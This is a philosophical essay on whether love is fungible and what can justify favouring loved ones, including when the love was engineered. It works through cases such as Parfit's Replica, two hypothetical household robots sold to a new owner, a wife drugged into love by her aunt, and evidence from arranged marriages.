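Suppose Jack's parents sold the nanny, and by the next morning it was as devoted to the buyer's daughter as it had been to Jack. Jack would probably wonder whether it had ever loved him. Most people think those we love aren't fungible, meaning nobody else could take their place without loss. Money is fungible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because nobody loses anything by exchanging a ten-dollar bill for two fives. If the nanny could exchange Jack for another child as easily, it seems to have loved something other than Jack.

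### Duplicates and better matches

It is hard to say why ordinary love doesn't transfer to anyone with the same qualities. If Hanna loves Tom because he is patient and funny, another man who is just as patient and funny should suit her equally well, and she should leave Tom for anyone who is more so. *What Is this Thing Called Love?* contrasts love with a taste for chocolate. You can switch to a better brand today and still have truly liked the old one yesterday, but if you quickly left a new partner for somebody wittier and more beautiful, your friends would doubt that you had been in love.

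The puzzle also arises when nobody better is available. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau asks us to imagine that a close friend is leaving forever for a planet just like ours, where her life will go equally well. An exact physical and psychological duplicate will take over her life here. Most of us would feel we had lost someone, even though the duplicate has every quality we liked in our friend.

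Derek Parfit thought such feelings were irrational. He imagines falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to create a Replica of herself, and says he ought to love the Replica too. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, points out that Parfit wouldn't say this about Mary's twin, who would have no memories of the months he and Mary had spent together. The Replica would seem to remember them perfectly. Brogaard (2015), in *On Romantic Love*, observes that a man who loves one of two nearly identical twins doesn't love the other as much. That is true, but Parfit could agree, so only the Replica tests his view.

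### Why Tom and nobody else?

Robert Kraut (1986) compared loving someone to using a name, relying on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names work. If all you believe about the singer Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist", you're mistaken, but you still mean him and not the real songwriter when you use his name, because the name has a history that leads back to him. The word "stapler", by contrast, applies to anything that fits the description. Kraut thought that love for a particular person works like a name. Tom's patience may have first attracted Hanna, but her love now belongs to Tom and doesn't move to a more patient man.

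Amélie Rorty replied that love should respond to change. She thought love has a history because two people keep changing each other. In an example of hers that Wong discusses, Louis first loves Ella for her crisp way of playing Scarlatti, and later comes to appreciate her moods and how still she sits when she listens to music. Rorty suspected that people who want someone to love them "for themselves" really want the love to last. Grau disagrees, because a man with a month to live knows his new love can't last, but may still want his lover to love him and not just his blue eyes and his skill at croquet. Grau adds that Kraut never said love must survive every change, and in fact wrote, "Every love has its limits." Wong also objects to Rorty's view that if Louis now loves Ella for her moods, it isn't clear why he shouldn't leave her for a woman whose moods he would like even more.

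Robert Nozick thought that lovers form a "we" and that each comes to see it as an extension of themselves. If Hanna left Tom for a better man, she would destroy part of who she is. Neera Badhwar objects that this would make it impossible to stop loving someone no matter what they became, which sounds more like addiction than love. Nozick could answer that losing part of yourself is harmful, but that people like Bonnie have good reason to accept the harm. But his account also makes Hanna's reason for staying partly self-preservation, when Tom presumably hopes that she is staying for him.

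Kolodny appeals to the relationship itself, since only Tom has spent ten years with Hanna. On a similar view from Jennifer Whiting and Neil Delaney, many men may have qualities that would justify Hanna in loving them, but she has a history with only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why merely having loved Tom in the past should justify loving him now, if he has lost the virtues that first attracted her. The best reply is that their history includes much more than her past feelings. For example, they nursed each other through illnesses.

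This answer also helps with duplicates, but only if the past matters in itself. If Hanna valued her history with Tom merely because it helps them get along, a Replica with all of Tom's memories would do just as well. Grau thinks we care about what actually happened, as we do with paintings. Most people would refuse a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* because Leonardo didn't paint it. Similarly, Tom's Replica would remember the ten years but wouldn't have lived through them.

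Grau doesn't think we can fully justify caring about the past in this way, or that we need to. A woman who wants to survive, and not just be replaced by someone exactly like her, may be unable to say why. That doesn't make her irrational, and Grau thinks our attachment to particular people is just as basic. This is a good answer to Parfit's charge of irrationality. It does less to justify favoritism, because the stranger in the river could fairly ask why an attachment that needs no reason should decide who drowns.

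### Maria, Omar and two robots

"I care about Maria" is about one woman, while "I care about whoever owns me" is about anyone who fits a description, which Maria may happen to fit. Two hypothetical household robots, Juno and Kit, have minds and can care about people. Maria has owned them for three years. Juno cares about Maria, while Kit cares about whoever holds the account it serves. On June 1, Maria sells both accounts to Omar because she is short of money. Nobody alters either robot's memories or programming.

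| Date and event | Juno | Kit |
|---|---|---|
| May 31: Maria has a migraine | Sits up with her | Sits up with her |
| June 1: Omar takes over | Does what he asks, but misses Maria | Greets him as warmly as it greeted her the day before |
| June 2: Maria has another migraine | Worries about her and wants to go to her | Remembers what helps, but has no wish to bring it |
| June 3: Maria and Omar are both drowning | Wants to save Maria first | Wants to save Omar first |
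| July 1: Maria buys both robots back | Is overjoyed | Is devoted to her again and doesn't miss Omar |

Kit cared about its owner both before and after the sale on June 1. Its attitude stayed the same, but its owner was now Omar. Nobody could have told the two robots apart by watching them in May. Maria could have learned more by asking each of them what it would do if she sold it. Kraut thought that we can tell what an attitude is directed at by asking whether something else could take the original's place.

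The duplicate test would not have revealed that Kit's devotion could pass to another owner. If an exact copy of Maria had walked in on May 31, Kit would have ignored her because she didn't own the account. Grau's example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars helps explain why. One collector wants the guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock. Another wants any guitar that Hendrix played, and would happily exchange one for another. Both would turn down a new copy, since Hendrix never touched it. Kit is like the second collector, because it would accept any new owner in Maria's place but not someone who merely resembles her.

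A robot like Kit could become more like Juno. Kraut allowed that a name may first attach to someone because of a description and then stay with that person. Similarly, a robot might leave the factory caring about its owner, whoever that is, and after a year with Maria care about Maria herself. It might even decide to stand by her. Nyholm, quoted by the Rackham Graduate School, says that someone who makes a choice can think about the options and has values to base a decision on. He doesn't rule out robots that come close to this. A company that wanted its robots to be easy to resell would have a motive to keep them from becoming attached to a particular person.

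### A widow, a nurse, a soldier and a dog

A widow who remarries may go on loving her first husband for the rest of her life, and her love for the second has to grow separately. If the first had been lost at sea and came back ten years later, she would be torn between the two men, whereas Kit would only need to know who held the account. Some things do depend on the role. She might name either man as her next of kin because he was her husband at the time. But if she told her new husband that she would love anyone who was married to her, he would have reason to be hurt.

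A nurse's devotion to her patients is much more like Kit's, or like the concern of Frankfurt's donor, who can help any poor person. When one patient goes home and another takes his bed, the nurse looks after the new patient just as carefully from the start. She doesn't have to get over the first patient, because her care never depended on being attached to him. She may also have grown fond of him and still wonder months later how he is doing, but that is a separate attachment.

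A soldier also owes the new captain obedience from the moment the old one hands over command. Armies want this because soldiers personally devoted to the old captain might follow him into a mutiny. Soldiers who miss him can still obey his successor.

Suppose Vera has to give Nell to a new owner. The dog doesn't understand ownership, so a change of owner on paper won't change whom she is devoted to. She may well wait at the door for Vera on the first night. Shelter dogs quickly become attached to someone who spends time with them, so Nell might settle within days, but she would be forming a new attachment to the person who feeds and walks her, not transferring her old one. Similarly, a widow could fall in love again within a month and still have loved her first husband for himself.

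### Was Kit's devotion love?

Kit's devotion seems to be loyalty to a role and not love, because it passes to the next owner. But Velleman's view suggests an objection. Bagley explains that, for Velleman, how we value people makes them irreplaceable, not how we came to select them. Perhaps Kit values each owner in turn for that person's own sake. A foster mother may love every child who comes to her, even though an agency decides which children come.

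But the foster mother doesn't stop caring about a child when the agency moves him. She wonders whether he is sleeping and whether anyone knows that he hates peas. Kit stops caring about Maria on June 1, although she is the same person she was the day before and needs help just as much. Ordinary love can end too, but usually because of something about the beloved or something that happened between the two people. If Juno stopped loving Maria because it felt betrayed when she sold it, that would at least be a response to Maria, whereas Kit responds only to a change in who holds the account.

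Parfit's argument doesn't help Kit either. He thought love should extend to Mary Smith's Replica because the Replica has her character and apparent memories, but Omar has neither Maria's character nor her memories.

Devotion can also pass to a new owner because somebody alters the robot. Suppose that on June 1 the company rewrites Juno so that it loves Omar and feels nothing for Maria. Juno now behaves exactly like Kit. But if robots can love, Juno loved Maria on May 31, and the company ended that love and induced another. Jack therefore can't tell from the nanny's new devotion alone that it never loved him. He would have to find out whether the company changed the nanny when his parents sold it, or whether it had only ever cared about whichever child lived in the house.

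### Reasons that come with a role

Even if Kit doesn't love Omar, it may have reason to favor him. A nurse on duty should give her own patients their medicine before she helps on another ward, even if she can't stand them. She accepted the job, her patients are relying on her, and patients in general do better when a particular person is responsible for each of them.

Kit never agreed to work for Omar, so it lacks the first of these reasons. But if Omar is diabetic and relies on Kit to bring his insulin, Kit should do that before helping a neighbor with her shopping. Omar could rely on Kit this way from its first day with him, so Kit's role may justify some favoritism before the two have any shared history.

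Reasons of this kind have limits. The nurse's job requires her to put her patient first on the ward, but not to pay his debts before anyone else's. A role also has to be defensible. The job of a gangster's bodyguard may include shooting a witness, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. If Kit is a person, "owner" looks like another indefensible role, since owning a person is slavery. Kit would still have a reason to help Omar because he needs insulin, but not because he bought Kit.

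Some duties outlast the role that created them. Maria told Kit a great deal in three years, and Omar may ask what she used to say about her sister. Kit should refuse to tell him, as a nurse should keep a former patient's secrets. But Kit is now devoted only to Omar, so that devotion won't lead Kit to protect Maria. Either Kit must also care about keeping confidences, or someone must make sure that Maria's secrets aren't transferred with the account.

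If Kit's job includes looking after Omar's safety, that might give it a reason to save him from the river first. Juno has the same job, but it has also spent three years with Maria, whom it loves. If Juno saves Maria, Omar may complain that it neglected its duties, and he may be right. Maria would have a weaker complaint if Kit saved Omar. She can be grateful that Kit sat up with her through her migraines, as a former patient can be grateful to a nurse, without expecting to be saved before the person now in Kit's care.

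## Can an attachment survive learning how it was produced?

Nora and Sam met at a dinner fifteen years ago, married and had two children. When Nora's aunt Edith dies, Nora reads in Edith's diary that Edith picked Sam out for her, arranged the dinner so that the meeting would look like chance, and put a drug in Nora's morning coffee for the next month to make her fall in love with him. As far as Nora can tell, Sam knew nothing about it. Nora has not had the drug since that month.

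We can ask whether Nora will go on loving Sam now that she knows, and whether it is still reasonable for her to. The answers can differ. She might be so shaken that she can't bear to be near Sam for weeks, although he has done nothing wrong and is as good a husband as he was the day before. Conversely, a man who discovers that his online girlfriend was a fraudster working from a script may go on longing for her, although the woman he loved never existed.

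Some experiments suggest that learning the cause of an impression often fails to remove it. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the researchers explained this, students given high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. In 1998 Craig Foster and colleagues reviewed experiments on attraction and found that physical arousal, for instance from exercise, affected how attractive people found someone even when the source of the arousal was obvious. The impressions in these experiments were only minutes old, so they are a poor guide to a long marriage. But the experiments give Nora a reason not to treat the mere persistence of her feelings as a sign that they are reasonable.

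Nora will probably be angry. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper on well-meant manipulation, discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly brings two people together. The paper suggests that people who discover such meddling are often hurt, frightened or angry, which is plausible, though it offers no data. It argues that even if they like the result, they have a fair complaint against the meddler for treating them as pieces in her own schemes. It also holds that love does not benefit someone who is unwilling to have it. So Edith may not have benefited Nora fifteen years ago, when Nora wanted to finish her degree in peace. But the paper allows that a manipulator can change what is in a person's interests, so Nora's marriage may be good for her now. In either case, her complaint is against Edith, not Sam.

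### How to debunk a belief

Philosophers call an argument that discredits a belief by explaining where it came from a debunking argument. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, gives the evolutionary version in everyday terms: "you just believe what you do because you evolved to", so you aren't justified in believing it. The philosopher Guy Kahane has set out the general form, which is roughly this:

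1. A certain cause explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That cause doesn't track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. So the person isn't justified in holding the belief, unless it has some other support.

Richard Joyce illustrates this with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you found out that your belief came entirely from such a pill, you should stop relying on the belief until you had looked up the battle. Napoleon did lose, which shows that a debunking argument can succeed against a true belief. Kahane (2014) stresses this point in *Evolution and Impartiality*. A debunker claims only that we have lost our grounds for holding a belief, so replying that the belief's origin doesn't make it false fails to answer the argument.

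Kahane also imagines people who disagree about why their cult leader is so great, then discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to arguing about which of his virtues is the most impressive. If Nora had found the diary in her fourth week with Sam, when she thought he was the kindest man she had ever met, she would have been in much the same position.

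### What there is to debunk in love

A debunking argument works only against something that can be mistaken, such as a belief. Its force against Nora's love therefore depends on whether love involves a belief or something else that can be mistaken.

On appraisal views, learning how an attachment was produced can undermine the grounds for it. If Nora loves Sam for his patience, as Jollimore might say, and the drug would have made any man seem patient, then her impressions from that month are no evidence that he is patient. Velleman's version is less vulnerable to this problem. He thinks everyone has the worth that love responds to, so the diary gives Nora no reason to doubt that Sam has it, only reason to doubt that she was responding to it at first.

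On Frankfurt's bestowal view, there may be nothing to debunk, because love needn't rest on a belief that the beloved deserves it. The diary might leave Nora ambivalent about Sam, but the way her love began wouldn't by itself count against it. Her love also passes Christman's test if she doesn't feel alienated from it once she knows its history, though her judgment is more trustworthy now than it would have been while the drug was still affecting her.

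On the relationship view, what matters is whether the relationship Nora values is real. In another of Amélie's schemes, she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died in an accident. Suppose the widow forgives him because of this and then learns the truth. She may still feel tender toward him, but the change of heart she was responding to never happened. Nora's fifteen years with Sam, by contrast, really happened, even though Edith started the relationship.

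### What Nora can still believe

Nora has many beliefs about her marriage, and the diary doesn't affect them all equally.

| Nora's belief | Where it stands now | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| "We met by chance." | It is false. | Nothing more |
| "I could tell in the first weeks how kind he was." | It has lost its support, because the drug might have made anyone seem kind. | Letters from that month, and what her friends thought of him then |
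| "He is kind." | Fifteen years of evidence now support it. | How he treats people who can do nothing for him |
| "He has never deceived me about us." | It stands if he knew nothing. | The rest of the diary, and Sam's own account |
| "We have looked after each other." | The diary gives her no reason to doubt it. | Her memories against those of their children and friends |
| "I would have fallen for him anyway." | She has no good evidence either way. | Probably nothing |

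Whether Sam knew matters most. If he did, he has said nothing for fifteen years while she told their friends about that lucky dinner. She would have reason to doubt his honesty, and many of her happy memories would look different, although the events in them still happened.

Nora's later evidence about Sam can still be good, even though she would never have stayed to collect it if Edith hadn't drugged her. A dishonest review might send you to a dentist who then looks after your teeth well for fifteen years. You would have good evidence that he is competent, despite having gone to him for a bad reason.

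A greater worry is that people in love tend to see each other in the best light. The drug made Nora love Sam, and that love may have led her to overlook faults that a less devoted woman would have noticed. She should give extra weight to evidence that doesn't depend on her affection, such as the opinion of a brother who has never much liked Sam. She can also try to look at Sam afresh. Cushing describes Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who dislikes her son's wife, makes herself look again, and arrives at a truer and kinder view. Nora would have to be ready to arrive at a less flattering view of Sam.

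Nora might even wonder whether what she feels is love. According to Cushing, the philosopher Larry Herzberg divides love into passion, emotion and commitment, and thinks we can doubt some of these more easily than others. Nora can hardly be wrong about whether she feels passion for Sam. She has more room for doubt about her commitment to him, and more still about her emotions, because it isn't always clear what they are directed at and several other emotions are easily mistaken for love. But Herissone-Kelly's couples can't tell whether drugs have given them authentic love, and Nora is better placed than they are because she has gone almost fifteen years without a dose.

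### Growing up in the wrong part of Montreal

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his politics. Boot explains in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that Cohen acquired his radical belief in equality while growing up in a working-class Jewish part of Montreal. Cohen knew that if he had grown up in an upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city, he might have acquired milder views backed by equally good arguments. He noticed the same thing about his philosophical training. He learned at Oxford to distinguish statements that are true because of what their words mean from those that are true because of how the world is, but he would probably have learned to reject that distinction at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked it.

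Cohen argued that it is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival without good reason, and that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than the other side's. And many people can easily be brought to see that their upbringing, not better grounds, explains which side they are on. Cohen disliked the conclusion that such people are irrational, but he couldn't find the mistake in the argument, and he invited others to look for it.

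Boot replies that Cohen confuses what started a belief with what now sustains it. Cohen first accepted the distinction because he studied at Oxford, but he later read the articles for and against Quine and decided that Quine was wrong. He could have decided otherwise, as Kant did when reading Hume led him to abandon the views he had grown up with. Boot is right that Cohen's reading counts for something, but it may not be enough, because clever people at Harvard read the same articles and came to the opposite conclusion, and Boot grants that upbringing influences how we reflect as well as what we believe.

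In a 2010 paper on the complaint "you just believe that because", Roger White doubts that facts about upbringing add much to the challenge that disagreement already poses. If equally able people have weighed the same evidence and reached the opposite view, Cohen should worry wherever he went to university. If they haven't, he needn't worry that he learned something from his teachers. Most of us believe that the earth is round because adults told us so when we were small. Cohen accepted that this belief is perfectly rational, since there are much better grounds for it than for thinking the earth is flat. The cause of a belief is evidence of error only if we have reason to think that cause unreliable, as we do with Edith's drug but not with a good teacher.

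Cohen's argument also applies less to love than to political belief, because loving someone usually doesn't require rejecting a competing view. If Edith had chosen a man called Marcus, Nora would probably have spent fifteen years loving him instead. But loving Sam doesn't commit her to thinking that Marcus is less lovable, so she and Marcus's wife needn't disagree about anything. The diary proves Nora wrong only if she believed that Sam was the only man she could ever have loved.

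### Would any attachment be left?

Hanna met Tom because someone seated them together at a wedding, and a seating plan is no more likely than a drug to lead someone to love a kind man. If such causes discredit Nora's love, they seem to discredit everyone's. This resembles the parity argument, except that it casts doubt on people's grounds for their beliefs about those they love.

The best reply is that an unreliable beginning discredits an attachment only until the attachment has a better basis. Hanna has had ten years to find out what Tom is like, and Nora has had fifteen with Sam. After a week, Ines has very little to go on except what the drug makes her feel. A new father knows even less about his daughter's character, but he only needs to be right that she is his daughter, and he usually has good evidence of that.

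Evolution may also explain why we think that kindness or a shared past counts in someone's favor, and Nora can't check this belief by asking her brother, since he evolved in the same way. The utilitarian Peter Singer has used this kind of explanation against partiality. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) addresses a problem from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it reasonable to pursue one's own good and also reasonable to promote everyone's good equally, but couldn't find a way to choose between them. According to Kahane, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution can explain why we favor ourselves and our families, but can't explain why anyone believes that each person's good matters equally. If so, a debunking argument removes our grounds for partiality and leaves impartiality untouched.

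Kahane doubts some of these evolutionary claims but grants them for the sake of argument. He points out that the principle of caring equally about everyone's good doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, we need further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains favoritism. Animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants. So if the argument works against partiality, a parallel argument removes our justification for believing that the stranger's suffering is bad. If we can defend our belief about suffering despite its origin, then a belief doesn't lose its justification merely because evolution explains it, and the argument against partiality fails.

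Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies the argument to values in general. She lists judgments that people in many cultures accept, such as that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing other men's children, and the mothers wouldn't have held it against them for long.

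Street argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist might say that evolution's influence on our values had nothing to do with the truth about what is valuable. In that case, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. The realist might instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp the truth about value. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that parents who felt they had to help their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. She also thinks a realist can't rely on careful reflection to correct our values, because we can test them only against our other values, and evolution has influenced them all.

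Nora is in a much better position than this. The drug affected what she thought of one man for one month, and she can judge him by ideas about kindness she had before she met him. Nobody can check all of their values at once in the same way.

Street herself concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes taken as a whole, there is no independent truth for evolution to have pushed us away from. Frankfurt's view is similar, since he also thinks that nothing is important apart from what people care about. Nora could still be mistaken about what she has reason to do, because a particular judgment may not fit with the rest of what she values.

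Realists who want to defend partiality can't use that response, but they can use Kahane's reply to Singer. It means that anyone who thinks Hanna may not save Tom before a stranger needs an argument that doesn't depend on how she evolved to love him, though it doesn't prove that she may save him first.

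## What can still justify favoring someone when the attachment was engineered?

Suppose we conclude from the case of the pill on the riverbank that love by itself gives nobody a reason to put one person ahead of another. Then love gives Nora no reason to save Sam before a stranger, and it gives Hanna none to save Tom. But Nora and Sam have been married for fifteen years, he relies on her, and losing him would devastate her. Those facts might justify favoring him even though her love began with her aunt's drug.

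### What a shared life adds

Kolodny (2010), in *Which Relationships Justify Partiality*, tries to explain how a shared past gives people reasons. The philosopher Brewer-Davis presents the view as starting from single encounters. If somebody helps you on the road, you have reason to be grateful and to return the favor. A traveler who gets help from many people owes each of them something, and he can move on once he has repaid them. But if one companion gives him all that help, he has reason for an open-ended concern for that companion. Kolodny calls this "resonance", meaning that the right response to a long history with one person resembles the right responses to the encounters within it but is more than their sum.

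Sam has sat up with feverish children and driven Nora to her mother's funeral. If different people had done these things, she would owe each of them some gratitude. Because Sam did them all, she has reason to care how his life goes from now on, regardless of how she came to be at that first dinner.

Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why one companion should matter more than many helpers. She answers that people who spend time together change each other's beliefs, desires and values. This gives each of them reason to acknowledge how the other has shaped them, and to take some responsibility for how they have shaped the other. One person's influence over many years also gives a life a coherence that passing strangers can't give it, much as a story by one author is more coherent than one to which everybody adds a sentence.

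Brewer-Davis thinks an encounter connects people in the relevant way only if one of them can communicate a thought or feeling to the other. So this account doesn't give a drugger a place in the victim's life just because the drug changed the victim's desires. Edith communicated nothing to Nora by drugging her, while Sam has been talking to Nora for fifteen years.

Samuel Scheffler gave a different argument in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997). He thinks that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. If I said that I treasured my friendship with Lee but had no more reason to help Lee than anyone else, you would doubt that I treasured it. Scheffler concludes that a relationship gives people responsibilities when they have good reason, on balance, to value it, even if they didn't choose it. This helps with engineered attachments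 because a drug that makes Nora value a marriage can't also make it worth valuing.

In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) objects that such views misdescribe what it is like to act well toward someone close. In an example of his that Drake discusses, you know of a plot to harm your friend. You would think you owed it to your friend to warn them, and you probably wouldn't think about the friendship at all. Keller therefore argues that the reason comes from the friend's own value. He says a friend and a stranger can have the same value, but what that value requires of you depends on your relationship to each of them.

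Lord thinks Keller goes too far if he means that we have no reason at all to love a person until we stand in some relationship with them. On Lord's view, we already have those reasons, and a relationship strengthens them. Similarly, you have a stronger reason to see a good exhibition on its last day, but the last day gives you no reason to see a bad one. Sam's danger gives everyone on the bank a reason to help, and fifteen years of marriage make that reason stronger for Nora. Lord finds it plausible that a man ought to save his wife even before three strangers. That is a large effect to attribute to a marriage, but a marriage is at least the right kind of thing to strengthen someone's reasons, and it is much harder to see why a pill would do so.

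Kolodny, Scheffler and Keller all require a relationship, which a drug can't supply. Lord doesn't always require one. He thinks that a man who meets a woman at a party and is quickly taken with what she is like can be justified in favoring her a great deal before they have any relationship. But his love has to come from appreciating her, so a drug that produced concern without appreciation wouldn't give Ines this justification. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, leaves more room for drugs. She argues that only loving relationships can ground special duties, and that two capable adults have one only if certain desires are mutual. A drug might supply those desires within a day. But if mutual desires were enough, the old problem would return, because a couple could still give themselves duties by swallowing two pills.

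*The Justification of Associative Duties* argues that the duties in a relationship can't come from its benefits. Nora's marriage makes her and Sam happier, and it wouldn't survive if neither put the other first. But Nora is free to turn down a benefit to herself, so such a benefit can't require anything of her. Benefits to the other person raise a similar difficulty, because a grown son may refuse everything his father offers but can't cancel all his father's duties by doing so. And if the total benefit determined how strong the duties were, a bond that helped millions of citizens a little could outweigh the bond between a parent and a child. If this argument is right, health and happiness may be good reasons to take a love drug, but they can't explain what a couple owe each other afterwards.

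### Pirates, prison gangs and white separatists

Gangs have shared histories too. Their members protect one another, often making great sacrifices, but this doesn't seem to justify their favoritism. Kolodny replies that pirates and prison gangs come together to wrong outsiders. Those wrongs call for guilt, amends and perhaps keeping away from one another, so their history as a whole doesn't call for loyalty.

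Brewer-Davis thinks this conclusion is too hasty. If one pirate nursed another through scurvy, and the other whittled him a peg leg, she thinks they have some reason to look after each other. She seems right that the nursing gives them a reason, though Kolodny also seems right that plundering together does not. A pirate can owe his friend a share of his last food without having to help him raid the next ship or refuse to testify against him.

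Racist groups are a harder case for Kolodny, because he also allows reasons for favoring people one has never met. Two people who worked separately on curing cancer, or went to the same school, may have reason for solidarity. White separatists could say they share a cause too. But on Kolodny's principle, the right response to a shared history resembles the right response to one's own part in it. Someone who has spent years in a racist movement should regret it, and the fact that others have done the same gives him no reason to favor them.

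Suppose one white separatist once drove another to the hospital in a snowstorm. The passenger may have a reason to help the driver before a stranger, whether the stranger is black or white. But his history with the driver gives him no reason to help white strangers before black ones.

A marriage with an engineered beginning differs from a gang because the couple haven't come together to harm anyone, but its history may include a serious wrong. Edith's drug was part of what happened between Edith and Nora, so Nora's marriage to Sam includes no such wrong if Sam knew nothing. Ines and Paul's marriage does include one if Paul put the drug in her tea. Brewer-Davis points out that Kolodny says little about histories that mix good and bad, which probably include those of most marriages.

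### Evidence from arranged marriages

We have no studies of marriages that began with a love drug. The nearest evidence comes from arranged marriages, in which relatives choose or propose a partner and love, if it comes, often follows the wedding.

In the most famous study, Usha Gupta and Pushpa Singh gave a standard love questionnaire in 1982 to 50 couples in Jaipur, India, half of them in arranged marriages. Couples who had married for love scored higher among newlyweds, but arranged couples scored higher among those married for more than five years. This seems very encouraging, but the study compared different couples at each stage instead of following the same couples over time, and with only 50 couples, there were very few at each stage.

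Later results are less dramatic. Pamela Regan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 58 Indian Americans, 28 of them in arranged marriages, and found no difference between the groups in love, satisfaction or commitment. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte (1990) used a much larger and more representative sample of 586 women in Chengdu, China. Women who had chosen their husbands were more satisfied than those in arranged marriages, however long they had been married. In Nepal, Keera Allendorf and Dirgha Ghimire (2013) found that people who had a say in choosing their spouse reported better marriages, as did people who had been married longer.

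So love can grow in a marriage that other people arranged, but it doesn't reliably become as strong as love in marriages people chose. Even this may be too optimistic, because some couples can't easily leave or admit to being unhappy, and those who divorce usually drop out of the sample.

The comparison between arranged marriage and drugs is also loose. Many people in arranged marriages met their partner beforehand and could have refused, and nobody altered their feelings, so their attachments are grown. They also marry first and fall in love later, while Ines fell in love before she married. A woman who has spent twenty years in an arranged marriage without ever falling in love may have more reason to save her husband than Ines has after a week, because the couple have raised children and cared for each other's parents.

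The studies do support the modest claim that a couple can build something worth having even if neither of them chose how it began. Nora and Sam could do this too, provided she was able to notice how he treated her and leave if he treated her badly. She probably was able to, because she has not had the drug since the first month. If Edith had gone on drugging Nora's coffee for fifteen years, Sam's kindness would still have been real, but it would be harder to say that Nora had understood the marriage she was taking part in.

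### Reliance and grief

Some philosophers think our duties to people close to us come from more general duties. Lange mentions the duties to keep promises, show gratitude and help people we have made especially vulnerable to us. The last can apply before two people have much history.

Everyone drowning in a river is vulnerable, so B's danger alone doesn't distinguish B from the stranger. But suppose Sam has epilepsy and swims only when Nora is on the bank. He has gone without other protection because she has always been there, and she has let him. Saying that she only started coming because of a drug would be a poor excuse. Similarly, a stepfather who takes a bonding drug and wins a boy's trust can't justify withdrawing when the drug runs out by saying that the affection was chemical.

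A week after the wedding, Ines can't yet appeal to a shared life with Paul, but she can appeal to the grief she would feel if she lost him, which might hurt as much as Hanna's would. Lange notes that almost everyone who accepts any permission to be partial thinks people may favor their own interests to some extent.

But this only permits her to save Paul, without requiring it, and the permission is limited. If she must choose between Paul and one stranger, someone will die whatever she does, and it seems reasonable for her to spare herself the grief. If there are two strangers, she would be letting an additional person die to avoid that grief. Her case is weaker still if the drug will wear off by Friday and end her grief anyway. And if she is willing to bear the grief and saves someone else, her grief gives Paul no grounds for complaint.

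### When the beneficiary is the manipulator

So Ines may be permitted to save Paul first even if he drugged her, but it doesn't follow that he can demand it. The law can similarly limit what wrongdoers may claim. In 1882 a young New Yorker named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and might have changed his will. The will was valid, and the statutes made no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court still refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

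If a neighbor had poisoned Elmer's grandfather without Elmer's knowledge, Elmer would have kept his inheritance. Sam is in that position, since Edith's wrong doesn't count against him. Paul is like the real Elmer, who did the poisoning himself. But the court could not ask the grandfather what he wanted, whereas Ines is alive and can choose to let Paul benefit from what he did to her, even if he has no right to that benefit.

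Brewer-Davis's example of a school bully supports this. The bully affects her victim greatly, while the victim hardly affects her. Brewer-Davis infers that the bully has responsibilities toward the victim, but the victim has none toward the bully. A week after the wedding, Paul has changed Ines's life far more than she has changed his, and he did it by wronging her. He owes her an apology and whatever would help to put things right. If he has already quit his job because he counts on her devotion, his reliance on it gives him no grounds for complaint, just as a man who builds a house on stolen land can't complain about losing the house.

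The case is less simple after twenty years. Suppose Paul has nursed Ines through cancer and she now has some duty to look after him. G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people can lack the standing to condemn an act, even a wrong one, if they share responsibility for it or have done similar things. Paul might therefore lack the standing to reproach Ines for leaving him in the river, but their daughter could still say, "You should have saved Dad." Paul might have regained some standing if he had confessed years earlier and Ines had stayed with him, knowing what he had done and free of the drug.

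Ines might also start counting Paul's interests for less than a stranger's. Lange describes a possible permission to do this, under which you may give a stranger one unit of happiness when you could have given an adversary three. In *Partiality, Asymmetries, and Morality's Harmonious Propensity*, Lange and Brandt (2023) argue that partiality against people is not a mirror image of partiality toward them, and that the extent of the interactions within a relationship affects the two differently. That fits this case, because a single cup of tea might be enough to lose Paul the place ahead of strangers that usually takes years to earn.

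### The person left in the water

Scheffler raised a complaint on behalf of outsiders in *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994). In Lange's small society, the third person comes second in emergencies. The other two also show each other generosity they might have shown the third person, and their new duties to each other sometimes override what they already owed that person. It seems unfair that people who already enjoy a good relationship should get these advantages as well.

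One reply is that Nora owes Sam more than she did before without owing the stranger any less. That does little for a stranger who needs the only rescuer. A better reply is that most strangers are close to somebody too, and could expect the same preference from that person. But this works only if people can't buy or steal that preference. If a patient drugged the surgeon who allocates kidneys, the others on the waiting list would have a complaint against the patient, and against the surgeon too if she moved him up. She shouldn't move her husband of thirty years up the list either, because her job requires her to be impartial.

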